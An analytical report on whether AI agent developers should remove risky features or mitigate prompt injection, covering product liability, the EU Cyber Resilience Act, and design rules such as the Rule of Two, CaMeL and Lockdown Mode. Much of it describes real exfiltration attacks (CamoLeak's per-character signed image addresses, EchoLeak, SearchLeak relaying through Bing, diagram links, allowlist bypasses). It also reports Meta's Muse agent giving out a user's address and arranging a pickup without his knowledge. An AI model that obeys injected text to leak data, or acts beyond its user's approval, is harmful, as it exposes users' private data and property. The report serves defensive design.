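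Someone suing the filter company could point to two alternatives, a version that only writes drafts and the recipient check that a competitor already sells. The recipient check is especially damaging to the company's defense because it keeps most of the feature's usefulness, costs the same to run and prevents far more harm. The filter company would probably lose a design-defect claim. The recipient-check company would probably win, since its users would lose more by having only drafts than they would save. The test therefore becomes stricter as the industry improves, and a feature that is defensible one year may be defective the next because someone else found a better safeguard.

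Removing one feature fits the test fairly easily because the assistant without that feature is the alternative design. A claim that nobody should sell email assistants at all would be much harder to win. But product liability mostly covers injury to people and damage to property, so a company that lost only money in a leak might have to sue under its contract or for negligence instead. US courts also have not agreed on when software counts as a product.

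### The Cyber Resilience Act in December 2026

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a direct legal duty to remove risky features, but most of it does not apply until 11 December 2027. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. In December 2026, therefore, the Act would not require either company to remove a feature, though both might have to report an attack.

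The EU Cyber Resilience Act may not cover an AI assistant at all. *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarises guidance that the European Commission issued in July 2026. The Act covers assistants and browser extensions that users install, but usually not assistants they reach only through a website. Processing on a remote server counts as part of an installed product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or was responsible for its design. A company that built its own model would therefore probably have to treat the model as part of the product. It is less clear whether a company that rents a model from someone else would have to do the same.

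A covered product that goes on the market from 11 December 2027 must meet a list of requirements based on an assessment of its risks. They include having no known exploitable vulnerabilities, being secure by default and being designed to limit "attack surfaces", the points where an attacker can try to get in. The first requirement probably doesn't rule out every agent that still sometimes obeys injected text, though it would if taken literally. The requirements apply only where the risk assessment makes them relevant, and the list also requires products to protect the availability of their essential functions.

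The filter company would still have trouble showing that unattended sending was secure by default when it knew that 40% of the harm got through. Shipping the feature switched off, or adding the recipient check, would be much easier to defend. The recipient-check company could probably keep its feature on. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the level of security a product needs may differ from the risk its maker is willing to accept, so neither company could justify its decision just by saying that it accepts the losses.

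The Act exempts products that went on the EU market before that date from these requirements unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards, but the reporting duties cover older products too. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a product designed before the Act applied can still fall under it, but that compliance does not necessarily mean a redesign. If other rules require a product to work with outside systems and a security requirement would prevent that, the manufacturer has to document the conflict and reduce the risk another way. A developer might then have to keep a connection it would prefer to remove.

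The Act also makes removal fairly easy. A company that makes a "substantial modification" has to reassess the result as a new product, so an older product would lose its exemption. According to the Act's introductory text, a security update that changes what the product can do usually doesn't count as substantial if its only aim is to lower risk and the product's intended purpose stays the same. Removing unattended sending from a general office assistant should meet both conditions. Removing web browsing from a product sold as a browsing agent might not, because little of its purpose would remain. A developer can make a removal less likely to count as substantial by describing it in the original risk assessment, since the rule is aimed at changes the manufacturer did not foresee.

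### Criteria for a decision

The law and the engineering standards agree more about the filter company than about the recipient-check company, where the answer depends largely on how each treats the value of a feature. A developer can use the table below before it has reliable figures for the formula.

| Criterion | Evidence needed | Points to removal | Points to keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm left after mitigation | Tests by attackers who adapt, counted in harm rather than blocked attempts | More than removal would leave, by a wide margin | About the same as removal would leave, or less |
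| Type of protection | A description of what the software refuses whatever the model does | It looks for signs of an attack | It refuses everything without permission |
| Displacement | Total harm by all routes, with a comparison group | Attackers have few other routes | Most of the harm comes back |
| Value beyond the substitute | A trial withdrawal, and interviews with the heaviest users | Most users barely notice | Some users have no workable alternative |
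| Worst single incident | The most an attacker could do with the agent's tools | More than the developer could compensate | A fixed limit keeps it small |
| Who bears the harm | A list of the people in the data and accounts the agent can reach | Outsiders who never chose the agent | Mainly users who understand the risk |
| Time to a better defence | A tested prototype and a release date | Many months, or unknown | Weeks, with little harm expected meanwhile |

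## Rendering: images, links and diagrams in AI replies

Images in AI replies are a good first test of these criteria because developers have tried almost every kind of repair on them, and security researchers have documented many of the failures. The problem is external images, which the browser fetches from someone else's server. An assistant can draw a chart or show a picture its developer stores without contacting anyone else.

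### How a picture sends data out

In the bookkeeper's case, an attacker could have leaked the salaries by getting the assistant to display an image. This works because a web address can include extra text after the server's name, and the server can record that text. Websites routinely use such text, for instance to pass on a search term.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger described an early case in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Text on a web page, such as a comment or an advertisement, could make Microsoft's chatbot add an image to its reply, with data hidden in the image's address. The browser sent that data to the attacker's server when it loaded the image, without a click. The image can be a single transparent pixel, so the user sees an ordinary answer. A link can also carry data, but normally sends it only when somebody clicks. Diagrams and web page previews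 can contain links, outside images or both.

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. An office assistant without the first two would be of little use, and Willison thinks the third is generally the easiest to remove.

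### Permitted domains

Willison has recorded these leaks since 2023, including an attack on ChatGPT that Roman Samoilenko published that April. OpenAI began to address it in December by having its website check whether each image was "safe" before displaying it. Willison called this half-baked, because the iPhone app still lacked the check and an inventive attacker might get data past it. By August 2024 he had also recorded leaks in Google's Bard, NotebookLM and AI Studio, the writing assistant Writer, Amazon Q and GitHub Copilot Chat.

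Amazon stopped Q from producing links at all. Developers more often chose a list of permitted domains. A website can send the browser a content security policy that lists the domains it may load images from, and the browser blocks images from any other domain, whatever the model writes. GitHub blocked images from untrusted domains when researchers found the leak in Copilot Chat in the VS Code editor, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*.

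An allowlist of domains is in principle the stronger type of protection, because it is enforced outside the model and blocks anything not explicitly permitted. But it permits whole domains, and an attacker may be able to receive data somewhere on one of them. Willison recorded four allowlists that failed for this reason.

| Product | Permitted domain | How an attacker could receive data there | Response |
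|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard, 2023 | google.com | Anyone can run a small program on part of it | Google reported a fix |
| Writer, 2023 | cloudfront.net | Anyone can rent space on it | Writer first denied that this was a security issue, then closed the route |
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | A domain whose registration had lapsed | Researchers registered it themselves | Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the agent's links |
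| Superhuman, 2026 | docs.google.com | A Google form stores the data in a request | Superhuman issued a fix |

In the Superhuman case, one malicious email led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including medical and legal ones. A stricter developer would permit only domains it runs itself, as GitHub had done on its own website.

### CamoLeak: GitHub removes images

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how a company researcher got past GitHub's protections in June 2025. He put instructions in the description of a proposed code change, in a comment that GitHub hides from readers. Copilot Chat read the comment when another user asked about the change. Because Copilot works with the permissions of the person asking, it could also open that person's private projects.

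GitHub's policy blocks images from outside domains, so GitHub displays outside pictures through Camo, a proxy server that fetches each picture and passes it on. Camo accepts only addresses that GitHub has already signed, so an injected instruction can't make the model compose a new address containing stolen text. A researcher got around this by obtaining a set of signed addresses in advance, one for each character, and having Copilot spell out private text by choosing among them. The order of the requests reaching his server revealed the text. In tests, he extracted the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project and the results of a search for cloud access keys.

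Camo's signatures prevented the model from writing new addresses, as intended, but choosing among existing ones also conveys information. Choosing one of k addresses conveys log₂ k bits, so a set of 64 gives 6 bits per image. With 1,000 addresses, two images could convey a six-digit login code, since the 1,000 × 1,000 possible pairs are enough to represent all 1,000,000 codes.

GitHub responded to CamoLeak on 14 August 2025 by disabling image rendering in Copilot Chat completely. Users probably lost little, because they mostly ask Copilot Chat about code. They could still upload screenshots and diagrams for analysis, which GitHub had made possible that April. CamoLeak gave no reason to remove that feature, because reading an uploaded picture doesn't require a request to a stranger's server.

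It is unclear whether GitHub has since brought back outside images. Neither Legit Security nor the OECD's incident entry, *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets*, mentions their return.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot: one route at a time

Microsoft kept more of its display features and patched them repeatedly. It was the first company to fix the image leak, after Rehberger reported it in 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. In 2024 he found another way to leak data through the company's office assistant. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* explains that characters invisible to the user could hide stolen data in a clickable link.

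Researchers at Aim Labs then found EchoLeak, which needed no click. Ravia (2025) called it a critical vulnerability in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The attacker sent one email, and Copilot leaked data after retrieving that email to answer an unrelated question. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, the attack got past a classifier that looked for injected prompts and a step that removed outside links. Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. A later attack still used an image, so Microsoft had closed this chain of flaws without removing images altogether.

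Microsoft's Copilot can draw diagrams from text descriptions written in a language called Mermaid. The researcher Adam Logue hid instructions in a spreadsheet that made Copilot collect recent emails, encode them and put them in the link behind a fake login button in a diagram, according to daily.dev's summary. Clicking the button sent the emails to Logue's server. By September 2025 Microsoft had removed interactive links from Copilot's diagrams, Red Hot Cyber reports. Users kept the diagrams and lost only the ability to click on parts of them, which few people are likely to have needed.

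That autumn Rehberger noticed that Copilot could also display small web pages as previews inside a reply. Microsoft had stripped ordinary images from these previews, but the pages could still request background pictures and fonts. A preview normally stayed closed until the user opened it, but an attacker could get Copilot to open it by including an instruction in the injected text. The lists of permitted domains differed between Word, Excel and other programs, and some appeared to include domains that individual employees had added. Rehberger reported the leak on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix 140 days later, on 5 March 2026.

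Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address with instructions inside it. Copilot made images in its reply harmless only after it had finished writing, but the browser loaded them as the text arrived. The image address pointed to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was on the browser policy's permitted list. Bing's servers then fetched an attacker's address containing the stolen text, and the browser's policy had no control over that second request.

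On 3 December 2026, after Microsoft had patched SearchLeak, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) disclosed three more attacks, none of which needed a click. They sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft had patched them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the image route again ran through Bing, which suggests that the SearchLeak patch had closed only one way of using Bing as a relay.

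Several of these flaws are ordinary bugs, such as cleaning up a reply too late. But different flaws keep letting a stranger influence the contents of a request to an outside server, which suggests that the feature itself is the source.

Microsoft can fairly reply that researchers found the flaws before criminals did. The Next Web reports that the company has no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak, and the researchers who found ReLeak know of no real attacks. This is some evidence that patching has kept the harm low, but victims may not notice such a leak, and the preview leak stayed open for months after Microsoft knew about it.

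### Web-page previews in ChatGPT

Two flaws in ChatGPT's web-page previews in 2026 look more like bugs. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes how Check Point's researchers escaped the sandbox around a preview. ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox's settings still allowed pop-ups that were free of its restrictions. The flaw let data out even in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to prevent such leaks. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

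Parameter Labs found a different flaw in the same component. A victim who opened an attacker's shared chat and clicked the preview once could lose control of their account, because the attacker's code ran inside the victim's logged-in session.

Patching was a reasonable first response because it can fix both vulnerabilities without stopping anyone from previewing a harmless page. But developers can make far more mistakes with a preview that runs code than with a still picture. If more escapes turn up, the developer could keep the preview but stop it from running code, though that would make it much less useful for testing interactive pages.

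### What each option still leaks

The options below assume that the software around the model enforces them.

| Option | What can still leak | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| No outside images | Nothing through images; links and tools remain | Photos, maps and other pictures from the web |
| Developer-hosted copies | Very little if the developer makes the copies in advance; whole documents if a proxy fetches them on request | New pictures, and any that the developer has not copied |
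| Permitted domains | Anything an attacker can receive or relay through a permitted domain | Pictures from everywhere else |
| Click to load | The data of people who click | A click for each picture |
| Plain-text links | The data of people who copy the address into a browser | Quick access to sources |

How safe a hosted copy is depends on when the developer fetches the original. Camo contacted the outside server in response to the model's choices, so the attacker could observe them. If a developer instead copies every picture in a document when the document arrives, whether or not the assistant later shows any, the attacker learns at most that the document arrived. This requires storage, and the developer has to refuse any picture it has not already copied.

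Requiring a click before content loads protects users less than it seems to. Few people can tell whether a long string of characters in a web address contains data from their email, and Logue's fake button would have given them a reason to click. Copilot's preview also shows that the model must not be able to press the button itself.

Google and OpenAI use another check, which lets an address load automatically only if their search systems already list it as public. Rehberger thinks Microsoft should adopt it because it limits large thefts, but he warns that attackers can still leak small amounts. As in CamoLeak, an attacker can publish many pages in advance and have the model choose among them. Limiting the number of automatic requests per reply would slow the leak. With one request and 1,000 possible addresses, each reply could reveal about 10 bits, or half of a six-digit code.

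Any of these rules has to apply before the browser starts displaying the reply. In SearchLeak, the protection applied too late. The rule also has to apply everywhere the text appears. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's log viewer for developers displayed images from AI replies even when a developer had blocked them in the application itself. In May 2026, Willison recorded a similar problem in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, where the agent could email its own user without approval and opening the message loaded outside images.

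### Where removal costs little

In an assistant that mainly works with text, outside images are often the feature users would miss least. If the bookkeeper asks for a summary of an invoice, she loses almost nothing when the supplier's logo doesn't appear. Her charts still work, and she has no files or procedures to rebuild. But a leak could expose anything the assistant can read, including her colleagues' salaries. Because users lose so little, removal is the better choice under the decision formula even if successful attacks are rare.

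The benefit of removing images depends on how else the assistant can send data out. Suppose attackers get the assistants of 1,000 people to follow their instructions, and each assistant can display outside images. All 1,000 people could lose data. If the developer removes images but leaves clickable links, and 5% of people click, 50 still lose data and displacement is 5%. But if the assistant can also open any web address by itself, attackers may use that instead and steal from nearly everyone. Removing images would then achieve very little until the developer also restricted the assistant's browsing.

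Some products depend on outside content. People using a shopping assistant choose clothes and furniture by looking at them. A retailer with its own catalogue can host the photos, but a service that searches thousands of independent shops has to copy pictures that change every day, and may need permission. In a research assistant, links matter more than pictures because readers use them to check the answer. Readers can still do this with plain-text addresses, though they have to copy and paste them. Removing addresses altogether would make invented sources harder to spot.

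Coding tools are harder to judge. A web designer needs to preview pages, but the preview can often use pictures and fonts stored in the project, so the tool's developer can block outside requests and keep the preview. Google was more permissive with Antigravity, its coding tool, in November 2025. Willison quotes a researcher who reported a leak through images and learned that Google had classed it as "intended behavior". Google also listed data theft through prompt injection among the known issues it was working to fix. Outside pictures help a programmer reading documentation, but that seems a poor reason to expose the passwords and keys in the same project.

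A general assistant can show outside images in a conversation that contains no private data, and stop loading them before it opens the user's mailbox or files. The software has to make that switch, and it must treat anything the assistant remembers from earlier conversations as private data. A user planning a holiday would then see photographs of hotels until she asked the assistant to check the dates against her calendar.

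## Tool access: browsing, connected accounts and code execution

As with images, the danger of a tool depends on what else the agent can do. An agent can leak private mail, for example, only if it can both read the mailbox and send data out. The developer may therefore be able to keep both tools and remove only the ability to use them together.

### How harmless tools combine

Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that one tool can supply more than one element of the "lethal trifecta" of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. A mailbox holds private data, and anyone can add text to it by sending an email. A web browser brings in text from strangers and can also send data out. Code that an agent writes and runs can send data anywhere, but only if the developer gives it a network connection.

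A developer who reviews tools one at a time will miss the risk of data theft that comes from combining them. Suppose a company offers five tools that read private data, five that read strangers' text and five that send things out. A reviewer might reasonably approve each tool, yet together they form 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sets of three that allow theft. Withdrawing any one group of five breaks all 125 sets. The company could instead keep all fifteen tools and use software to track what the agent reads in each session. Once the agent has read both private data and a stranger's text, the software blocks every sending tool until the user starts a new session, which still counts as removal, though only for that session.

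Users can also create dangerous combinations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools to AI models, lets people add tools from makers who don't know about one another. Willison thinks vendors can do nothing to protect these users, who have to avoid dangerous combinations themselves. That is true of the companies that make individual tools, but the program that connects the tools has the full list and could block those combinations.

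Restricting combinations of tools would require accurate information about each tool, and some tools are too broad for a simple label. In 2025, GitHub's official MCP server combined three risky capabilities by itself. It could read public issues that anyone can file, open the user's private projects, and create proposed code changes that carried private data out. Blocking the whole server would have seriously disrupted programmers' work, while limiting each session to one project would have disrupted it less.

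### One email assistant under the Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

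"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Meta adapted the rule from one that Google's Chrome team uses for code. Under Chrome's rule, a program should do no more than two of these three things: handle untrustworthy input, use a programming language prone to memory errors, and run with high privileges.

Meta applied its rule to an email assistant much like the bookkeeper's. The table shows what she would lose with each property removed.

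| Property removed | How the developer removes it | What the bookkeeper loses | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | The assistant reads mail only from approved senders | Help with new customers and new suppliers | Write from an approved sender's hacked account |
| B, private data | The assistant has no access to her real mailbox or files | Nearly everything she wanted it for | Misuse whatever it can still send or change |
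| C, changing state and communicating | The assistant writes drafts, or sends only to approved addresses | Unattended replies to new addresses | Mislead her with a false summary or a bad draft |

Removing an email assistant's access to private data hardly works, because that data arrives in the same mailbox as strangers' text. Meta's example of an agent without such access is one running in a test environment. Letting the assistant read only mail from known senders is more practical, but invoices from unfamiliar suppliers are a large part of a bookkeeper's work. The bookkeeper loses least if the assistant stops sending email on its own.

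For other jobs, developers remove a different capability. Meta describes a research agent that has to fill in forms and visit arbitrary websites. Its developer removes access to private data by running the browser in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent inside a company has to access and change production systems, so its developer filters out material by unknown authors and provides human review for anything the filter blocks by mistake.

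An agent can also change properties partway through a session if its developer gets the order right. The bookkeeper's assistant could research a supplier on the live web and then open the payroll file, as long as the software cuts off all outside communication before opening the file and keeps it off. The opposite order would be unsafe because, after the assistant has read the payroll file, even a web search could leak a salary in its search terms.

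When a request needs all three properties at once, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously and needs, at minimum, a person's approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, a travel assistant asks the user to confirm each booking or deposit, and opens only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself.

### Harm that needs no leak

Deleting a mailbox can hurt its owner as much as leaking it. If the instruction hidden in the invoice were to delete every message from the tax office, the bookkeeper's assistant could follow it without sending any data outside the company. Cutting off outside communication would therefore break the trifecta without preventing the deletion. For this reason, Willison (2025) welcomed Meta's addition of "changing state" in *New prompt injection papers*. Under Meta's rule, an assistant that reads both strangers' mail and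 the bookkeeper's private files needs approval before deleting anything.

He soon objected to Meta's rule too, in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as safe, but he pointed out that this pair can do harm without any private data. For instance, an attacker could make an agent that rents cloud servers run up a huge bill. Meta could reply that property B includes "sensitive systems", such as an account that can spend a company's money. But then developers can't apply the rule just by counting properties, because they also have to judge how sensitive every system is.

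Memory also complicates the rule, which applies within a session and relies on each new session starting clean. OpenAI's dots, always-on personal agents launched in September 2026, keep working between chats and share memories with ChatGPT. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), users cannot view or delete a dot's individual memories. If an agent saves a stranger's instruction as a memory on Monday and opens the payroll file on Tuesday, the two sessions together contain everything an attacker needs. A developer who relies on session limits should mark memories formed from outside text as untrustworthy or discard them.

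Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. In September 2026 a man used Muse, Meta's personal agent, to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse agreed a price, gave the buyer the man's address and arranged a pickup without him realising that anyone was coming. It was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used an authorisation he had already given, and Meta was investigating. Meta had warned that its rule does not protect against agents' own mistakes, but requiring approval before Muse shared an address would have prevented this one as well as a deliberate theft.

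### Lockdown Mode: what OpenAI switches off

OpenAI has built the most prominent consumer limit on tool combinations. It introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting, for its business, education and healthcare plans on 13 February 2026, and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the setting disables tools "deterministically", so the restriction does not depend on the model recognising an attack. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the changes.

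| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, which may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies and cannot fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research, which writes long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | Users cannot let it connect to the network |
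| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them but can use files the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | The administrator decides |

A cached page is a copy that OpenAI already holds. When ChatGPT reads one, no request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives nothing even if the model has put stolen data in the address. The bookkeeper could still look up a tax rule that hasn't changed for a year, but she might get an outdated exchange rate.

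OpenAI acknowledges that injections can still reach the model through cached pages or uploaded files and make its answers wrong. It also warns that data may leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. The preview flaw that Check Point's researchers found was one such leak, though OpenAI could fix it without making the model harder to fool.

Apps are the largest exception. OpenAI advises administrators not to let users in Lockdown Mode use untrusted apps, or to let trusted apps make changes that a malicious outsider might be able to see. An assistant without email access can still leak a salary by writing it in a calendar invitation or in a folder shared with a supplier. Whether a tool with write access can send data out therefore depends on who can read what it writes, which may not be clear from the tool's name.

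Lockdown Mode also does not change the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a programmer has given Codex internet access, turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT does not protect Codex.

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels alongside Lockdown Mode for certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and its Atlas browser. The Codex label appears where a developer turns on internet access, and explains what will change, what could go wrong and when the access is appropriate. The same screen lets the developer restrict the agent to chosen domains and types of request. Labels are the weakest of the available responses, but they show users which features have risks that OpenAI considers unresolved. OpenAI will remove a label once it decides that its safeguards are good enough for general use, but it has not said what test a feature must pass.

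### Who should have it switched on?

OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most people. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the mode removes most of what makes ChatGPT's agent and research features useful. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, argued that this trade-off is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk.

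Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised the design but concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode to be safe from a determined attacker, ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against one. This follows from OpenAI's own description, though it doesn't settle whether everyone should have the mode on.

Locking down an assistant's riskier tools can be worthwhile for high-risk users even when it isn't worthwhile for everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use an assistant whose riskier tools are worth $50 a year to each of them. For 990,000 of them, the expected harm from those tools is $2 each a year. The other 10,000 handle payrolls, medical records or similar data, and their expected harm, including harm to other people, is $1,000 each a year. Locking down everyone would prevent at most about $12m of harm a year and cost $50m in lost usefulness. Locking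 down only the 10,000 would prevent up to $10m of harm and cost $0.5m.

The targeted version works only if the right people use it. If just a tenth of the 10,000 find the setting and turn it on, $9m of harm remains. The bookkeeper can open the payroll file, but she is likely to miss the setting because she isn't an executive and has no reason to think attackers care about her.

In a managed workspace, her employer can turn on Lockdown Mode for her by assigning her to a role that uses it. On a personal account, the developer could automatically restrict browsing and other tools once a conversation involves private data, as with outside images.

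Users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat from a menu. This makes the mode more bearable, but an attacker could persuade them to do it, just as criminals persuaded people to enable Office macros. For example, the attacker could plant text in a document that makes ChatGPT say in its summary that the full text is available only with Lockdown Mode off. An employer who controls the role can prevent this, and a developer could too, by making the change apply only to a new conversation without the private data.

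### What limits cost in finished work

Lockdown Mode removes whole features, but researchers have tried to keep agents more useful by restricting how outside text can influence their actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), starts from the principle that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The table applies four of the paper's six patterns to the bookkeeper's assistant.

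| Pattern | How it works | What the assistant can do | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Open or archive messages on her command | Summaries, since the model never reads the mail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its steps before reading any outside text | Summarise today's mail and send the summary to her manager | Steps that depend on what an email says |
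| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each email and returns only a short answer in a fixed form | Sort invoices from other mail | Free-form comparison of what the emails say |
| Dual model | One model uses the tools; another reads outside text but has no tools | Put a summary on her screen that the first model never reads | Decisions that depend on the summary's content |

None of these patterns guarantees a correct answer. With a fixed plan, an attacker can't add a recipient but may still change the summary's wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that the patterns make agents less general, and doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for specific jobs, where a developer can say in advance which actions are needed.

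*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Google DeepMind researchers, extends the dual-model pattern with a design called CaMeL. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send the payroll summary to Anna in human resources, one model reads only her request and turns it into a short program that finds the file, finds Anna's address and sends the file. A second model, without tools, extracts any details the program needs from emails. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before sending the file, it checks whether the recipient is allowed to have it. A hidden sentence in an invoice might make the second model return a wrong address, but the software would then refuse to send the file there. Willison had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, but he thought CaMeL broke that trend.

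On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended agent completed. AgentCap, a tool-checking layer, had a smaller loss on AgentDojo and a slightly larger one on InjecAgent. The two designs provide different guarantees and were tested with different models, so these results don't show which is better. But the results suggest that strictly limiting a tool's use can preserve far more of its value than removing the tool.

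A benchmark average may not predict what a given customer would lose. If the bookkeeper wants an assistant mainly to handle requests that arrive by email, almost all of her tasks depend on text written by strangers, and a fixed plan would fail at most of them. Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules about who may see what. If the rules are too strict, the bookkeeper will keep getting permission requests and may start approving them without reading them.

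Public usage figures are even less informative about V, the value users would lose. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) cites an estimate by the research company Sensor Tower that people downloaded Muse 2.5 million times in its first 13 days. This shows strong demand for a personal agent, but not how many people connected a mailbox or would mind if Muse could only draft replies. OpenAI could get better evidence from Lockdown Mode by recording which blocked tools people use each time they turn it off for one chat. People who choose the mode are unusually cautious, so these counts would probably understate how often everyone else would miss the tools.

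### Layers or limits

The main argument for layered mitigation is that it preserves the abilities people want from an agent. OpenAI combines safety training with monitoring, sandboxes and administrator controls, aiming for an agent that carries out the user's intended task even while someone is trying to mislead it. Layered mitigation can also reduce harms that limits on what an agent can send would not prevent, such as a false summary, because a model that ignores the injected text gives the right answer.

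Combining safeguards helps less when they are built on similar models, because they tend to fail on similar texts. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss only 0.1%. If half the attacks that pass one safeguard also pass the next, the three together miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, which is 25 times as many. Nasr and colleagues' results make this a serious concern, since combining detectors did not stop their attackers.

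Companies that favor layered defenses also use firm limits. *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) argues that agents need both rules enforced by ordinary software and trained models and classifiers for cases the rules didn't anticipate, because neither is enough alone. Anthropic's August 2025 pilot of a browser agent for Chrome shows why a company might want both. Safeguards cut the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%, and Anthropic also blocked the agent from financial websites. By November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model on a different test, but still called this a meaningful risk.

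Critics object to relying on layered defenses where a single failure could do serious harm. Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by web security standards. Eriksen, a security researcher, told Fortune that people are delegating authority to systems designed without strong isolation or a clear permission model. Stuckey has said OpenAI wants people to be able to trust its agent as they would a trusted friend. Willison replied that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because a friend who abused that trust would face social consequences, whereas an AI system would not.

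Firm limits can also be badly designed. A developer might restrict an agent to well-known websites, but OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses. If the software checks only the first address, an attacker can use a trusted site to redirect the agent to their own server, so the restriction has to apply to every address the agent is sent to.

Software rules are therefore best for actions a developer can describe in advance, such as sending a payroll file to an unapproved address, because they can block the action whatever the model has read. Nobody can write a similar rule against every misleading summary, so layered defenses are the only protection there. The hard cases are tools whose ordinary use looks the same as an attack, such as posting a reply to a stranger on a public forum. For these, the developer has to choose between requiring approval for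 each action, which the user may tire of, and keeping private data out of the session.

### What Dots and Muse allow by default

The leading consumer agents of late 2026 have all three properties in Meta's rule. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that dots can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems. To do this, they read outside material, use the accounts people connect and make changes in those accounts. The developers of the leading agents have kept all three properties and added checks.

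A dot has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. By default, the dot asks before opening each new website, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. Users can choose to allow every site, though OpenAI advises against it. Since 2 December 2026, a dot can also sign in to supported websites with a saved password if the user approves. When the user approves a login from the password manager 1Password, the password does not pass through the model, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal it.

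Hiding the password only partly protects the account. Once the user has approved a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, and an attacker who misleads it can use the account without learning the password. OpenAI uses other measures to limit the worst outcomes. Xcelcor reports that users must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, and that OpenAI designed dots to ask before a payment or booking. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts, and rules that users can write themselves.

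Blocking money transfers is the clearest case of removal here, provided the software enforces the block. Asking the user before making a booking is a mitigation, which works as long as the user reads the question. Whether an agent can take everyday actions in connected accounts depends more on what the user has allowed. Those actions include sending messages, which can also do serious harm by leaking data.

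Meta has put more of Muse's protection into the computer that runs it. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. The agent and its tools run in an isolated part of that machine, without access to real passwords. Everything they send to the outside world passes through a gate called the Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. Meta also pays researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user.

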